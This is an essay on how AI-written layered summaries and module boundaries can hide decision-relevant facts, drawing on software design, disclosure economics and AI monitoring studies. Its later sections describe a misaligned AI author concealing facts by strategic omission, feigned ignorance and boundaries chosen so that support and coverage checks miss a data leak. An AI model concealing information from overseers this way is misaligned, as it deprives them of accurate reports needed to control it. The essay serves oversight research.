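# How AI-written summaries and module boundaries can conceal what matters

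## Layered summaries, module boundaries and what counts as concealment

An abstraction layer is a shorter description of a system, which people use in place of the detail below it. Maps and companies' annual accounts are examples. Software engineers have relied on such layers for decades because large programs are too long for one person to read. AI agents now write much of the code, and AI systems can also write the descriptions people use to try to follow it.

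Suppose AI agents have written a product of 10,000 files. An AI system summarizes the files in groups of ten, then summarizes those summaries in groups of ten, and so on, producing layers of 1,000, 100 and 10 summaries and finally a single page. A manager reads the page and decides whether to approve the release. The AI system is the *author* of both the summaries and the module boundaries, meaning the way files are grouped under one description. The manager is the *reader*. The *source* of a summary is the material it summarizes, so the source of a bottom summary is code, while the source of the top page is ten other summaries. The manager can get from the page to any file by opening four documents in turn (a drill-down), provided each layer gives her a reason to open the right one.

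Systems roughly like this already exist. *CodeWiki* (2025) describes a tool that maps the dependencies between parts of a codebase, splits the parts recursively into a tree of modules, and documents the tree. The splitting step receives only the components' identifiers, which keeps the job manageable. The tool in *Code Comprehensor* (2026) follows the directory structure instead. When a branch is too large for the model to read at once, the tool works through it in chunks and feeds the text from earlier chunks into later ones, so the parent's page is based partly on summaries. *Remember Your Trace* (2026) gives the model a template for each module page. The model fills in the module's single responsibility, its public interface, and an explanation of why its components belong together, so readers get the justification for each boundary in the model's own words.

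### What a module hides

The classic argument for dividing software this way comes from Parnas (1972). *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* compares two designs for one small program. The program reads lines of text, forms every version of each line that results from moving words one at a time from the front to the back, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. The first design makes each processing step a module: input, shifting, alphabetizing, output, and a controller. These modules share tables in memory, so each depends on how the tables are laid out. The second design stores the lines in a separate module, and the rest of the program can reach the text only through function calls that return, say, the third character of a given word. If a programmer changes how the program packs characters into memory, every module in the first design has to change,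 but only one in the second does.

Parnas called the principle information hiding. Each module hides a design decision, and its interface, the part the rest of the program uses, reveals as little as possible about the module's inner workings. One benefit he expected was that the system would be easier to understand, because a person could study it one module at a time. He thought the second design had this property and the first lacked it, but he offered this as a subjective judgment and did not measure it.

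Parnas also noted that the two designs could produce identical programs once assembled. The division exists only in the representations that people use to change, document and understand the program, so an author can redraw the boundaries without changing what the program does, and tests that only run the program can't detect the change. He also warned against confusing a clean decomposition with a hierarchy. A system can have orderly levels and badly placed boundaries, so the pyramid of summaries from 10,000 files to one page guarantees only the levels.

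Parnas wrote for programmers, who need to use or change a module. A programmer who calls the line-storage module doesn't need to know how it packs characters. The manager with the release page has a different job, and she may need a detail that a good interface rightly hides from programmers. Whether hiding a detail does harm depends on who is reading and what they have to decide.

### Concealment depends on the decision

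Suppose one change in the 10,000 files adds customers' email addresses to the crash reports that the product sends to an outside company, and the top page does not mention it. A summary is *sufficient* for a decision if the best choice given the summary is also the best choice given the source. It *conceals* when it leads readers to a decision they would have made differently had they read the source. A summary can conceal even if every sentence in it is true and its author did not mean to mislead.

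Suppose a clean release is worth 10 to the company, a release that leaks addresses loses it 50, and holding the release is worth 0. The page doesn't mention a leak, and the manager puts the chance of one at 5%. The expected value of approving is then 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7, so she approves. If she had read the file, she would have held the release. The omission therefore counts as concealment and loses the company 50, even though she reasoned correctly from what she had. Without reading the file, she would have held the release only if she had put the chance of a leak above one in six.

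More generally, let $s$ be the source, $m$ the summary, $U(a,s)$ the value of choice $a$ when the source is $s$, and $a(m)$ the reader's best choice given only the summary. The loss from relying on the summary is

$$\max_a U(a,s) - U(a(m),s),$$

and the summary is sufficient when this is zero.

Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, has a close formal counterpart. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers an abstraction that groups situations by which action is best. This abstraction is as small as it can be without losing the best policy, and a policy worked out on it loses nothing when used in the full system. The manager deciding on the release has two options, so her smallest sufficient summary is one word, "approve" or "hold". That word is all she needs if the summary's author chose correctly, but she can't tell from it whether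 the author did. To check, she would need the source that the summary was meant to save her from reading.

Sufficiency also comes in degrees. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) proves that when an abstraction groups situations in which each action has nearly the same value, the error of the resulting choices in the full system has an upper bound. A page can be nearly sufficient in the same sense, and a small loss may be acceptable if it keeps the page short enough to read.

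Accounting and securities law apply a similar test, called materiality. The IFRS Foundation, which publishes international accounting standards, treats information as material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably influence the decisions of a financial report's main users. Staff of the IASB, the board that writes those standards, set out nearly the same wording for management commentary, referring to the decisions of investors and creditors who rely on it. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the Court of Appeals' standard, which counted every fact that a reasonable shareholder *might* consider important. It required instead a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. The difference is large for a release page, because almost any of the 10,000 files might matter, and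 a page that mentioned them all would no longer be a summary.

When relevance is tied to a decision, a summary that is good for one decision may fail the next. *KVMem* (2026), a paper on memory for long-running AI agents, explains that two different histories can produce the same lossy summary, and a later question may depend on how they differ. Such a summary cannot be guaranteed to contain the answer unless its author knows the question in advance. For example, a page that served the release decision well may be useless six months later to the person who must tell a regulator where the company stores customer records.

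### Loss without intent

Layered summaries lose facts even when every author does an honest job. If a minor fact must pass through four rounds of summarizing to reach the manager, and each round keeps it with probability 0.8, it arrives with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. For the fact to have a 95% chance of arriving, each round would have to keep it with a probability of nearly 0.99.

A rate of 0.8 is realistic for at least one kind of summary. When an AI agent's session grows too long for the model to take in, the surrounding software commonly replaces the history with a summary the model writes, which is called compaction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction in 44 real coding sessions, and found that the next summary kept 81% of them. The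 summaries lost 6.2% of the statements about what to build but 36.8% of the statements about what to leave alone. If those rates held at each of four layers, 77% of the feature requests and only 16% of the prohibitions would reach the top. Salle and colleagues hypothesize that the model keeps what it needs to continue, and that it can continue without the prohibitions but may not do so correctly.

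The multiplication is only a rough guide, because it assumes that every layer drops each fact independently and with the same probability. In a second experiment, Salle and colleagues followed three anti-cheating rules through long programming runs with many compactions. On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth was missing 1.93. If every step had lost rules at the rate of the first, fewer than 0.1 of the three would have been left by the tenth, but about one remained. This is probably partly because models differ so much. GPT-5.3-Codex was missing 2.73 of the three rules in an average summary and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51, and the average across models with high and low loss rates declines more slowly than multiplying by a single average rate would predict.

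Calling the lost facts "minor" may also understate the loss. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, had crowd workers shorten 16 medical abstracts in five steps, from about 2,000 characters to 64, with each person working from the previous person's text. Other workers cut the original abstracts directly to the same lengths. The chains correctly preserved each medical study's conclusion, the part a reader most needs, about 25 percentage points less often than the direct cuts did. One abstract reported that coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death, but that the association reversed once the researchers accounted for smoking and other factors. By the end of one chain, the text contradicted that finding, though no one in the experiment had a motive to mislead. When an intermediate summary was very good, the next person often preserved most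 kinds of fact at least as well as someone working from the abstract, but the conclusion remained an exception.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, separated the effect of shortening a text once from the effect of shortening it repeatedly. AI agents played 56 small game worlds with hidden rules. In one arrangement, eight agents played one life each, and each passed on a 300-character note based on the previous note and its own life. The notes had enough room, since the worlds' designers had fitted all the rules into 300 characters. Even so, all six models learned less this way than a single agent that kept its full history. In a variant, the note had the same limit, but its writer could read the record of every earlier life. On the worlds where the loss was largest, this recovered 70% to 82% of it, which suggests that most of the loss came from writing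 summaries of summaries.

Liu attributes this to rules that become apparent only across several lives, so a writer who sees one life and a note never sees the whole rule. Codebases contain facts like this too. If one file gathers email addresses into a log and a file in a distant branch sends that log to the outside company, neither file's bottom-level summary will show a leak, and the layers above are written only from those summaries. Whether anyone sees the problem here depends on where the module boundary falls. Liu's remedy, writing each summary afresh from the full record, is harder to apply to 10,000 files, because the layers exist so that no single reader has to read every file.

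### Fabrication, omission and misleading truth

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a taxonomy of deception by language models with three mechanisms. Fabrication produces false content, such as "No customer data leaves the company's servers." Omission leaves out relevant true information, as when the page lists forty improvements but not the crash reports. Pragmatic distortion uses true statements that mislead through framing, emphasis or implication. For example, "Crash reports now travel over an encrypted connection" may be accurate, but a manager who reads it will probably conclude that customers' privacy has improved.

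Following earlier work, Shi and colleagues define deception as output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs. Like the definition of concealment, this one does not require intent, but the two differ. A page that overstates the number of passing tests by two creates a false belief, but it conceals nothing if the manager would have approved the release anyway.

Researchers have studied the three mechanisms unevenly. Of the 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed, all test for fabrication, nine test for omission, and three touch on pragmatic distortion without making it their main subject. Omission and distortion get less attention because they are harder to test for. Someone has to specify what the text should have said to test for omission, and judge what a reader would infer to test for distortion. A model's good score for factual accuracy is therefore little evidence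 that its summaries would have included the email addresses the manager needed to know about.

### Three kinds of author

Models can produce identical text for very different reasons. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that wrongly tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement. The model may lack the facts and produce a plausible completion. It may have access to the evidence, which is mixed, but agree with the user because its training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged.

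The author of the release page could have left out the leak for several reasons. A *limited* author misses the leak, perhaps because the two relevant files never appeared together in its input. A *merely optimized* author has no hidden aim, but its training rewarded reports that look complete and successful, and mentioning an unresolved privacy problem makes a report look less so. A *misaligned* author has an aim that its readers would reject, and it omits the leak because the release serves that aim. Shi and colleagues place the first two cases under behavioral deception and the third under strategic deception, though they regard the two categories as ends of a continuum, with many real cases in between. To call an output strategic, they require evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance it, and selected the output on that basis.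 This evidence has to come from outside the page's text, for instance from varying the model's incentives or examining its internal states. An author is *untrusted* if it may have aims that its readers would reject, or if no one has established its honesty.

How well a retention rate measures risk depends on the kind of author. For a limited author, the 0.8 in the worked example is a sensible summary of the risk, because the facts it drops have no particular relation to what the manager would rather not miss. A merely optimized author drops bad news more often than other facts, and a second author with the same training will probably do the same. For a misaligned author, the average is almost meaningless, because the author could keep 9,999 facts out of 10,000, drop the one that would have stopped the release, and still beat an honest author that keeps 80% on any overall score.

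### Support checks and coverage checks

A summary can be checked against its source in two ways. A *support check* tests whether the source backs each statement in the summary, and a *coverage check* tests whether the summary leaves out anything in the source that matters to the decision.

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) automates a support check for agents that compact their own histories. Each time the agent's software produces a summary, a judge estimates how likely it is that each entry came from the environment's output or the previous summary. The method deletes entries with no identifiable source, but does not rewrite the rest or add new ones. The invented claim that no customer data leaves the company's servers should fail this kind of check. The accurate sentence about the encrypted connection passes, and so does the omission of the crash reports, because there is no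 statement to check. Since the previous summary counts as a source, a fact that was dropped two steps earlier is not restored either.

A coverage check runs in the other direction, from the source to the summary, and needs some account of what the summary should contain. Liu's 56 game worlds came with a list of 323 facts, so a grader could check any note fact by fact. In the worlds with the largest losses, one model's notes contained 47% of the facts when the model wrote from the full record and 24% when it wrote from the previous note. A codebase has no such list, so whoever checks the coverage of the release page must first work out which facts in 10,000 files bear on the release. The author had to make the same judgment to write the page.

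## The case for letting AI systems write the summaries

Someone has to know the 10,000 files to judge what belongs on the release page. The agents that wrote the code have already worked through it and can describe it in minutes for each release. The manager can't do this herself, so without an AI-written page she would often approve the release having read nothing about its contents.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, estimate that a person needs 2.5 minutes to read about 600 tokens (roughly 450 words). At that rate, reading all 10,000 files once would take about 417 hours, or more than ten 40-hour weeks, even if each were only that long.

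Compared with that alternative, even a summary that loses most facts is worth having. In the release example, the manager put the chance of a leak at 5%, and approving without further information had an expected value of 7. If an honest author's four rounds of summarizing alert her to 41% of leaks, the rate calculated earlier, she stops those releases and the expected value rises to about 8.0. Reading every file would raise it to 9.5, not counting the ten weeks it would take her.

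### Summarizing whole books

Wu and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used novel summarization to study whether people could supervise an AI system on a task too long for them to check directly. Their GPT-3 family models could process only 2,048 tokens at once, while the training books averaged more than 100,000 words. Software therefore cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarized each one. The model then summarized groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and repeated the process until one summary covered the whole book, usually three levels above the passages. The input at each step also included earlier summaries from the same level, so that the model could follow the story.

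A fixed procedure placed the cuts, preferably at chapter breaks or other gaps in the text, but with some randomness. Changing only the random seed produced significantly different summaries, so where the cuts fell affected what readers learned about the book.

To train the model, people first wrote summaries for it to imitate, then compared pairs of its own summaries. A second model learned to predict which summary people would prefer, and reinforcement learning trained the summarizer to score well on those predictions. People were told to penalize summaries for omitting important information and for including trivia. A person took over 12 hours to read a full book and another hour to summarize it, more than 50 times as long as a single step in the tree.

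This saving came from having people judge each summary only against its direct input. Above the lowest level, that input was other summaries, so people could not fault a summary for omitting a fact that was already missing from its input. Wu and colleagues thought fewer errors might have accumulated if people had been able to consult the book. They chose the simpler design because their models could read only a little text at once and the alternative would have complicated the software and the work.

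In the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, which the models had not seen in training, and rated the summaries. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, a rating that OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes as similar to the average human-written summary. Over 15% scored 5. But on average the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones, and whole-book summaries scored lower than the individual steps that produced them.

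Many of the summaries read like lists of events. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Wu and colleagues also saw limits in the method itself. A clue in a mystery may look trivial until a later chapter, and resentment between two characters may build through details that are each too small for a chapter summary. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model summarized this as a marriage proposal because it saw the passage without the rest of the chapter.

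A reader who doubts a statement can often use the tree to trace an isolated fact back to the passage it came from, but she can't do this for the missing presidency. A small follow-up test suggests that asking about it in advance might help. Wu and colleagues reran the summarizing process with a specific question added at every step, and the final texts contained correct answers to 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 when the model wasn't given the question. Both figures are low partly because many of the texts in the dataset seemed to be the wrong books. The method also requires a new pass through the whole book for each question.

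### A test with invented languages

Current models are far more capable than GPT-3. In a toy study from July 2026, researchers measured how much a strong model's summary helps a much weaker model, which stood in for a human overseer. The overseer they had in mind must decide whether to deploy a new AI agent based on 10,000 pieces of research by earlier agents.

The researchers built 48 synthetic languages from grammatical features of real ones. Each language had rules that applied widely, such as word order, and some rare exceptions. A strong model (Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 or Haiku 4.5) read 100 phrases with their English translations and summarized the grammar within a length limit. A weak model, Gemma-3-12B, then used the summary to translate 40 new phrases. All the models had a glossary, so the summary only had to convey grammar.

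Gemma translated 43% of the phrases correctly with Opus's best summary, which was limited to 150 tokens, or roughly a hundred words. It translated 40% correctly with all 100 examples and no summary, a difference within the margin of error, and 50% with both. Gemma also did better with Opus's summary than with the complete list of rules the researchers had used to generate the language. They traced the difference to wording, since Opus expressed the rules in a form that Gemma could apply. When Gemma wrote its own summary, it did no better than with the glossary alone.

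Overseers have to check work more often than produce it. The researchers gave Gemma one correct and one incorrect translation of each phrase, so guessing would score 50%. Its accuracy rose with the length of the summary to a maximum of 77%, higher than with the 100 examples. The summaries did not help an even weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, to translate, but it judged translations correctly 64% of the time with a summary and 51% with only the glossary. This is the study's most encouraging result for oversight, because it suggests that a summary can help readers check work they could not do themselves. Even at its best, though, Gemma misjudged nearly a quarter of the translations.

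Other results weaken the claim that whoever does the work is best placed to describe it. Sonnet translated 93% of the phrases correctly after reading the 100 examples, close to Opus's 99%, but its best summary helped Gemma only about as much as 15 examples did. In its summary of one language, Sonnet said that the verb went in the middle of the sentence, when it belonged at the end, and that a prefix for animals marked the singular. A reader with only the summary and a glossary would have struggled to catch either mistake. As the researchers corrupted the word order in more of the examples, Opus often stopped committing to one order, while Sonnet kept stating a rule even when half the examples were corrupted.

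These scores are a poor measure of whether a summary includes rare facts. In the checking test, the researchers broke each rule about as often as it appeared in the examples, so a summary that left out the rarest rule would have lost few points. They warn that in other settings the summary that is most useful on average might omit rare rules that confuse the reader, though they did not see this happen. The leak in the crash reports is a rare fact of this kind, since it affects only one or two files out of 10,000.

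The researchers also state that summarization does not help if the summarizer is scheming against its overseer. It can even leave the overseer worse off. Suppose the manager puts the chance of a leak at 20%. Without a page, she holds the release, which is worth 0. With a page, she believes its author is honest and would mention a leak, if there were one, with probability 0.41. If the author mentions none, her estimate falls to about 13%, below the one-in-six threshold, and she approves. Relying on the page is worth about 2.1 on average if the author is honest. If the author suppresses every leak, it is worth −2, which is worse than the 0 she would get without a page.

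### Summaries from a separate monitor

The system that did the work doesn't have to write the summary. In October 2024, Anthropic released a feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer, and it needed to find users who were abusing it. A single request to click a button doesn't show whether the user is testing software or running a click farm to defraud advertisers. Having people read all the traffic that automatic filters had not flagged was impractical and raised privacy concerns.

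*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's solution. A model condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a summary of a few hundred. It then summarizes hundreds of those summaries, usually from a single user, into a report with citations to representative interactions. The model is given a list of known harms but is also instructed to flag anything else that is overtly harmful. For example, the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover.

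Anthropic staff compared a sample of the lower-level summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether an interaction was harmful. This is direct evidence that AI-written summaries can cover what matters when the reader's purpose is known in advance. Sumers and colleagues found the upper-level reports harder to evaluate. In their workflow, reviewers opened the cited interactions and a random sample only if they agreed that a report pointed to a possible violation. This check can catch false alarms, but reviewers would not have opened the interactions behind a report that wrongly made a user look harmless.

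In August 2025, Tian, Zhang and colleagues tried hierarchical summarization on AI agents carrying out harmful instructions. For *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, they gave agents 52 tasks, such as disabling a firewall or stealing passwords, and had other models monitor the agents. Low-level actions are often ambiguous; copying a folder of pictures, for example, may be a backup or the first step of a theft. Monitors that read the agent's stated reasoning as well as its actions detected about 77% of the malicious tasks on average. Hierarchical summarization improved detection by up to 13%, with larger gains for the stronger monitor. Tian and colleagues still considered monitoring unreliable. Their measure counts only malicious tasks, so it does not show how many harmless ones the monitors would have flagged.

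The monitors, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote these summaries. The agent they watched was Claude 4 Sonnet, so in one pairing the same model acted and summarized, but in separate roles. The experiment was about users who misuse agents, and the agent did not report on its own work. The experiment therefore supports the use of summaries by an independent monitor, but gives no evidence that an agent's account of itself can be trusted.

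### Are good boundaries facts about the system?

An author free to group details however it likes can probably find a grouping that hides almost anything. *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) sets out a hypothesis that would limit this freedom. It holds that most systems affect distant things only through a small amount of information, that these small summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and that very different minds, including AI systems, will converge on roughly the same ones. For instance, a gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but anyone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs to know only the gear's angle of rotation.

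More formally, let $X$ be the detailed state of one part of a system and $Y$ the state of a distant part. A summary $f(X)$ is a good abstraction if

$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X)),$$

so that anyone who knows the summary learns nothing more about $Y$ from the remaining detail. Wentworth's slides for a talk, published by the Topos Institute, add that people can choose the chunks so that the summaries stay small. A good boundary is then one that little information needs to cross. This resembles Parnas's information hiding, but Wentworth treats such boundaries as something to discover in the world.

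A later formal treatment, *Natural Latents* (2025), identifies conditions under which one agent's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's. The concept must account for all the information that different parts of the world carry about each other, and it must be possible to work it out from more than one part. A gear's angle meets both conditions, since an observer can work it out from either side of the gear.

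Wentworth wanted to translate between human and AI concepts, but the hypothesis also suggests ways to spot a distorted summary. Independent authors should draw nearly the same boundaries, so an unusual one would stand out. A reader could also test a summary against the equation. A summary of the crash-reporting module that omits the email addresses fails this test, because the code still helps to predict what will appear in the outside company's records. Wentworth hoped to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that finds the abstractions in an environment and presents them in a standard form. A reader could compare an author's boundaries with its output. By his account, even the tools for testing the hypothesis were lacking in 2021.

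These checks may not work well on code. AI systems trained on similar human text might agree because of their shared training, so their agreement would be weak evidence about the system they describe. The physical examples also depend on noise or chaos to wipe out details over distance, but software preserves details exactly, and one character in one file can change what happens in another. *Natural Abstractions*, which formalizes proofs of several of Wentworth's results, also criticizes the research program's progress and its relevance to AI alignment.

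The main objection is that good concepts depend on people's purposes. A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who imagine a third island while sailing between two others and track its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook the imagined island for an emergency refuge, and the navigators found Western maps hard to understand. Another commenter distinguished the claim that useful abstractions exist from the claim that there is a unique set of them. Readers could reliably detect a distorted summary only if the set were unique, because otherwise an AI author could pick whichever of several equally good descriptions suited it. A third commenter pointed out that the best way to compress something depends on one's goals if the compression loses information, but not if it is lossless. This matters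 for a one-page summary of 10,000 files because it leaves out a great deal.

Wentworth replied that people's needs affect which natural abstractions they use, since islanders near the equator may never need a concept of snow. But he argued that the abstractions are discrete, so two people who both have the concept won't have slightly different versions of it. If he is right, an author could not shift a concept's meaning a little without leaving the set of natural ones. He added that natural abstractions capture information relevant to many things in many places, so it is likely to matter to whatever a given reader cares about. The email addresses in the crash reports are a harder case for this argument, because the manager's decision depends on them but almost nothing in the product does.

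## The case that true statements can mislead

A misaligned author that knows about the leak in the crash reports can conceal it without lying, by leaving it out. Economists have studied this kind of omission for decades, usually with a seller who knows a product's quality and a buyer who doesn't. Their best-known result is that leaving things out doesn't work if the seller can't lie and the buyer is skeptical enough.

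### Why silence can be bad news

Economists call the argument unraveling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. Suppose a release has a quality between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The author knows the value and can either prove it to the manager or say nothing, but it can't state a false value. It always acts to make her estimate as high as possible.

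If the manager treated a page with no figure as average, she would estimate the release's value at 0.5. Any author with a release above 0.5 would then do better by proving its value. The releases still without a figure would average 0.25, so authors with releases between 0.25 and 0.5 would do better by disclosing too. The average of the rest would fall to 0.125, and the process would continue until every author with a release above 0 disclosed its value and the manager assumed the worst about any page without a figure.

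If this held for the release page, the manager could learn about the leak without opening a file. She would reason that an author that had traced the customer data and found it safe would have shown her proof. But this reasoning works only if the author has the information, the manager knows that it does, and proving it takes no effort.

### When the author may have nothing to report

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unraveling stops partway if the author may not know the value. An author can't prove that it is uninformed, so an author with bad news can stay silent and appear uninformed.

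Suppose the odds are even that the author is uninformed, and let $t$ be the value below which an informed author says nothing. A page with no figure comes either from an uninformed author, with probability 1/2 and an average quality of 1/2, or from an informed author hiding a value below $t$, with probability $t/2$ and an average quality of $t/2$. The manager's estimate when she sees no figure is therefore

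$$\frac{\frac12\cdot\frac12+\frac t2\cdot\frac t2}{\frac12+\frac t2}=\frac{1+t^2}{2(1+t)}.$$

An author whose release is worth exactly $t$ is indifferent between disclosing that value and hiding it, so this estimate must equal $t$. That gives $t^2+2t-1=0$, so $t=\sqrt2-1$, or about 0.41. Informed authors hide every value below this threshold.

The manager's estimate of 0.41 is right on average across all the pages without a figure, but she can't tell whether a given release's authors are hiding something or know nothing. Her estimate is too high in the first case, where releases average 0.21, and too low in the second, where they average 0.5.

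More capable authors reduce this concealment less than one might expect. If the author is uninformed with probability $q$, the same calculation gives a threshold of $\sqrt q/(1+\sqrt q)$. Authors still hide everything below 0.24 when $q$ is 10%, and below 0.09 when it is 1%. The hidden news is always the worst, and it includes a leak that costs the company 50.

With AI authors, the doubt about what they know is reasonable, and the mistakes of limited authors give cover to misaligned ones.

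Researchers can rule out ignorance as an excuse in an experiment. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a benchmark in which AI agents handle customer complaints for companies that would profit from denying a refund or another remedy. Before each conversation, the same model answers a neutral question about what the customer is entitled to under the policy and given their record. The benchmark scores the agent for deception only if that answer was correct. The manager could question the author of the release page in the same way, but she would have to know in advance to ask about customer data.

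### When the reader can check only one thing

The manager can also open a few of the files. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, modeled a listener in this position. A speaker makes a request, and whether the listener should accept it depends on two facts. The speaker knows both, can say anything, and wants the request accepted regardless. The listener can check only one. Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rule that leads her to the wrong decision least often, given that the speaker will exploit whatever rule she adopts.

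Glazer and Rubinstein give the example of a job applicant with two previous employers, only one of whom the new employer has time to interview. Suppose his performance in each job is a number between 0 and 1, with all combinations equally likely, and the new employer wants to hire him if the two numbers add up to at least 1. If she ignores what he tells her, her best rule is to ask about one job and hire him if that number is at least 1/2. She is then wrong a quarter of the time. If she lets him choose the job, she should require at least 2/3, because he will choose the one that makes him look better. She is then wrong a sixth of the time, and they prove that no rule does better.

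The remaining mistakes are unavoidable. Suppose each job went either well or badly, and the employer wants only applicants who did well in both. An applicant who did well in both can show the employer one good reference, but so can an applicant who did well in only one, if the employer checks the reference from that job. Any evidence that persuades the employer to hire the strong applicant is therefore also available to at least one of the weak ones. As a result, the employer's probabilities of making a mistake about each of the three types of applicant must add up to at least one, which Glazer and Rubinstein call the L-principle.

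Their main result is that one of the best rules is always very simple. The speaker states his case. If it would justify a yes, the listener either rejects it, checks one particular aspect, or tosses a fair coin to choose between two such responses. When she checks, she accepts if the speaker told the truth about that aspect. She doesn't have to commit to the rule in advance, because the speaker has an optimal strategy that makes following the rule in her interest.

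Choosing at random which fact to check matters most when the request depends on how the two facts relate. In another of their examples, a judge wants to release a suspect only if two witnesses' testimonies contradict each other, but he has time to investigate only one witness. Neither testimony reveals a contradiction by itself. If there are ten equally likely versions of each testimony, a judge who picks the witness at random makes the equivalent of 5 mistakes over the 100 possible combinations, while the best rule without randomness makes 9. A leak that runs through two files has the same structure, so a manager who always opens the files that the author cites gives up some of her protection. Anthropic's reviewers kept more of that protection by opening a random sample of interactions as well as the ones a report cited.

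A single check helps less when there is more to check. With two aspects, the listener can always keep her mistakes to a third or less. She can reject everything, which is wrong whenever the request is justified, or check a random aspect of the speaker's claim, which misses at most half of the unjustified requests. Whatever the share of justified requests, one of these policies is wrong no more than a third of the time. If the manager can check only one of ten summaries, the same calculation raises the limit on her mistakes to 9/19, or about 47%. She could keep them to 50% without checking anything, by always approving or always holding, whichever is wrong less often.

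Learning from the author's choice of fact is harder than it looks. *Selected Facts* studies a closely related game and finds that, in the equilibrium that is best for the sender, the sender does not always reveal the strongest fact in her favor. The receiver therefore has to allow for the possibility that the sender is understating her case.

### Whoever draws the boundaries sets the questions

In all of these models, both sides know what there is to disclose. The employer knows that the applicant had two jobs, so she would notice if he never mentioned one of them. The reader of a layered summary knows less, because she gets much of her list of topics from the summaries themselves. If the release page has headings for performance, integrations and payments, she will notice if the payments section is empty. She is much less likely to notice that the page leaves out a question that doesn't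 fall under any heading. She can learn something from an omission only if she knows which question went unanswered, and whoever draws the module boundaries has a large influence on which questions she thinks to ask.

Suppose nobody involved in building a product intends any harm. One module "caches customer records" so that pages load faster. Another "syncs the cache to the analytics partner" every night so that the partner can compile usage statistics. Both descriptions are accurate, and a programmer would probably find both adequate. Together they mean that customer records leave the company every night, but that fact is not stated in any summary.

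A careful reader who sees both descriptions could still work it out. In the next layer up, the author lists the cache under performance, as "Pages load faster thanks to caching", and the sync under integrations, as "The analytics partner now receives nightly updates". Both sentences are also true, but the author has dropped "customer records" from one and "cache" from the other, so nobody who reads only this layer could connect them.

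Suppose the author had grouped the same code by the data it handles. A module called "Customer records" would contain the database, the cache and the sync, and its summary would have to describe what happens to customer records. If the summary didn't say where they go, the manager would see the gap and could ask. Parnas pointed out that redrawing boundaries need not change the program. In this example, the summaries are true under either grouping, but the manager would notice the omission only under the second.

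The usual checks don't help much. Each statement passes a support check, and a coverage check done one module at a time could also find nothing missing, because neither module contains the whole leak. Checking every pair of files would take far more work than reading every file, since ten thousand files make almost 50 million pairs.

Grouping by function is also good engineering. By Parnas's principle, the cache should hide how it stores things, and the sync should work the same way whatever the cache contains. An honest author would often draw this boundary, so the manager can't treat it as a warning sign. This is Dye's problem applied to boundaries instead of facts. A misaligned author can look through the decompositions that independent authors would accept and choose one in which the damaging fact falls between two modules.

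The best reply is that readers can bring their own questions. A company's privacy officer will ask whether customer data leaves the company, however the page is organized. Fixing such questions in advance makes an omission informative again, and a second informed party with a reason to speak up might do the same. Later sections examine both approaches. But a fixed list covers only the problems somebody thought to include, and the manager in the crash-report example is most exposed to a fact that neither she nor the privacy officer would have thought to ask about.

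### Strategic omission

Nobody hides the cached customer records on purpose. The post *Two memos from 2024* discusses deliberate concealment. Its author wrote the memos in mid-2024, while working at OpenAI, to explain to researchers there how a misaligned model might cause harm.

The first memo is about what it calls pivotal knowledge, which would significantly affect people's ability to stay in control of AI systems. Examples include knowledge of severe security holes in an AI company's servers and of how well aligned the model itself is. Strategic omission is when a model reliably leaves out such knowledge *because* it is pivotal, but still answers similar questions when little is at stake. For example, the model might describe a serious vulnerability that people already know about but omit an equally serious one that they don't.

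According to the memo, this would be hard to catch because the model can answer "I don't know" instead of constructing an elaborate lie. That answer makes the model look like Dye's uninformed author. People could easily verify the knowledge if the model shared it, but they are unlikely to discover it on their own. The only clear way to rebut the denial is to show that the model can supply the same information in another context. Better methods for eliciting models' knowledge might help, but most aim to improve average performance, and strategic omission is a worst-case failure.

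The behavior is also difficult for a model. The model must have pivotal knowledge, which was unlikely for the models of mid-2024, according to the memo. It must understand its situation well enough to foresee the effects of disclosure, and have a goal that disclosure would harm. It must also withhold the knowledge however people phrase the question. It usually doesn't know what people have asked its other copies, so inconsistent answers could expose it.

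Writing summaries removes part of this burden. The model in the memo faces a direct question and has to deny something. A model writing a release page may never be asked, so it only has to leave the fact out and choose headings that don't lead readers to ask about it. But if several copies summarized the same files under different boundaries, each would still have to recognize the same fact and omit it.

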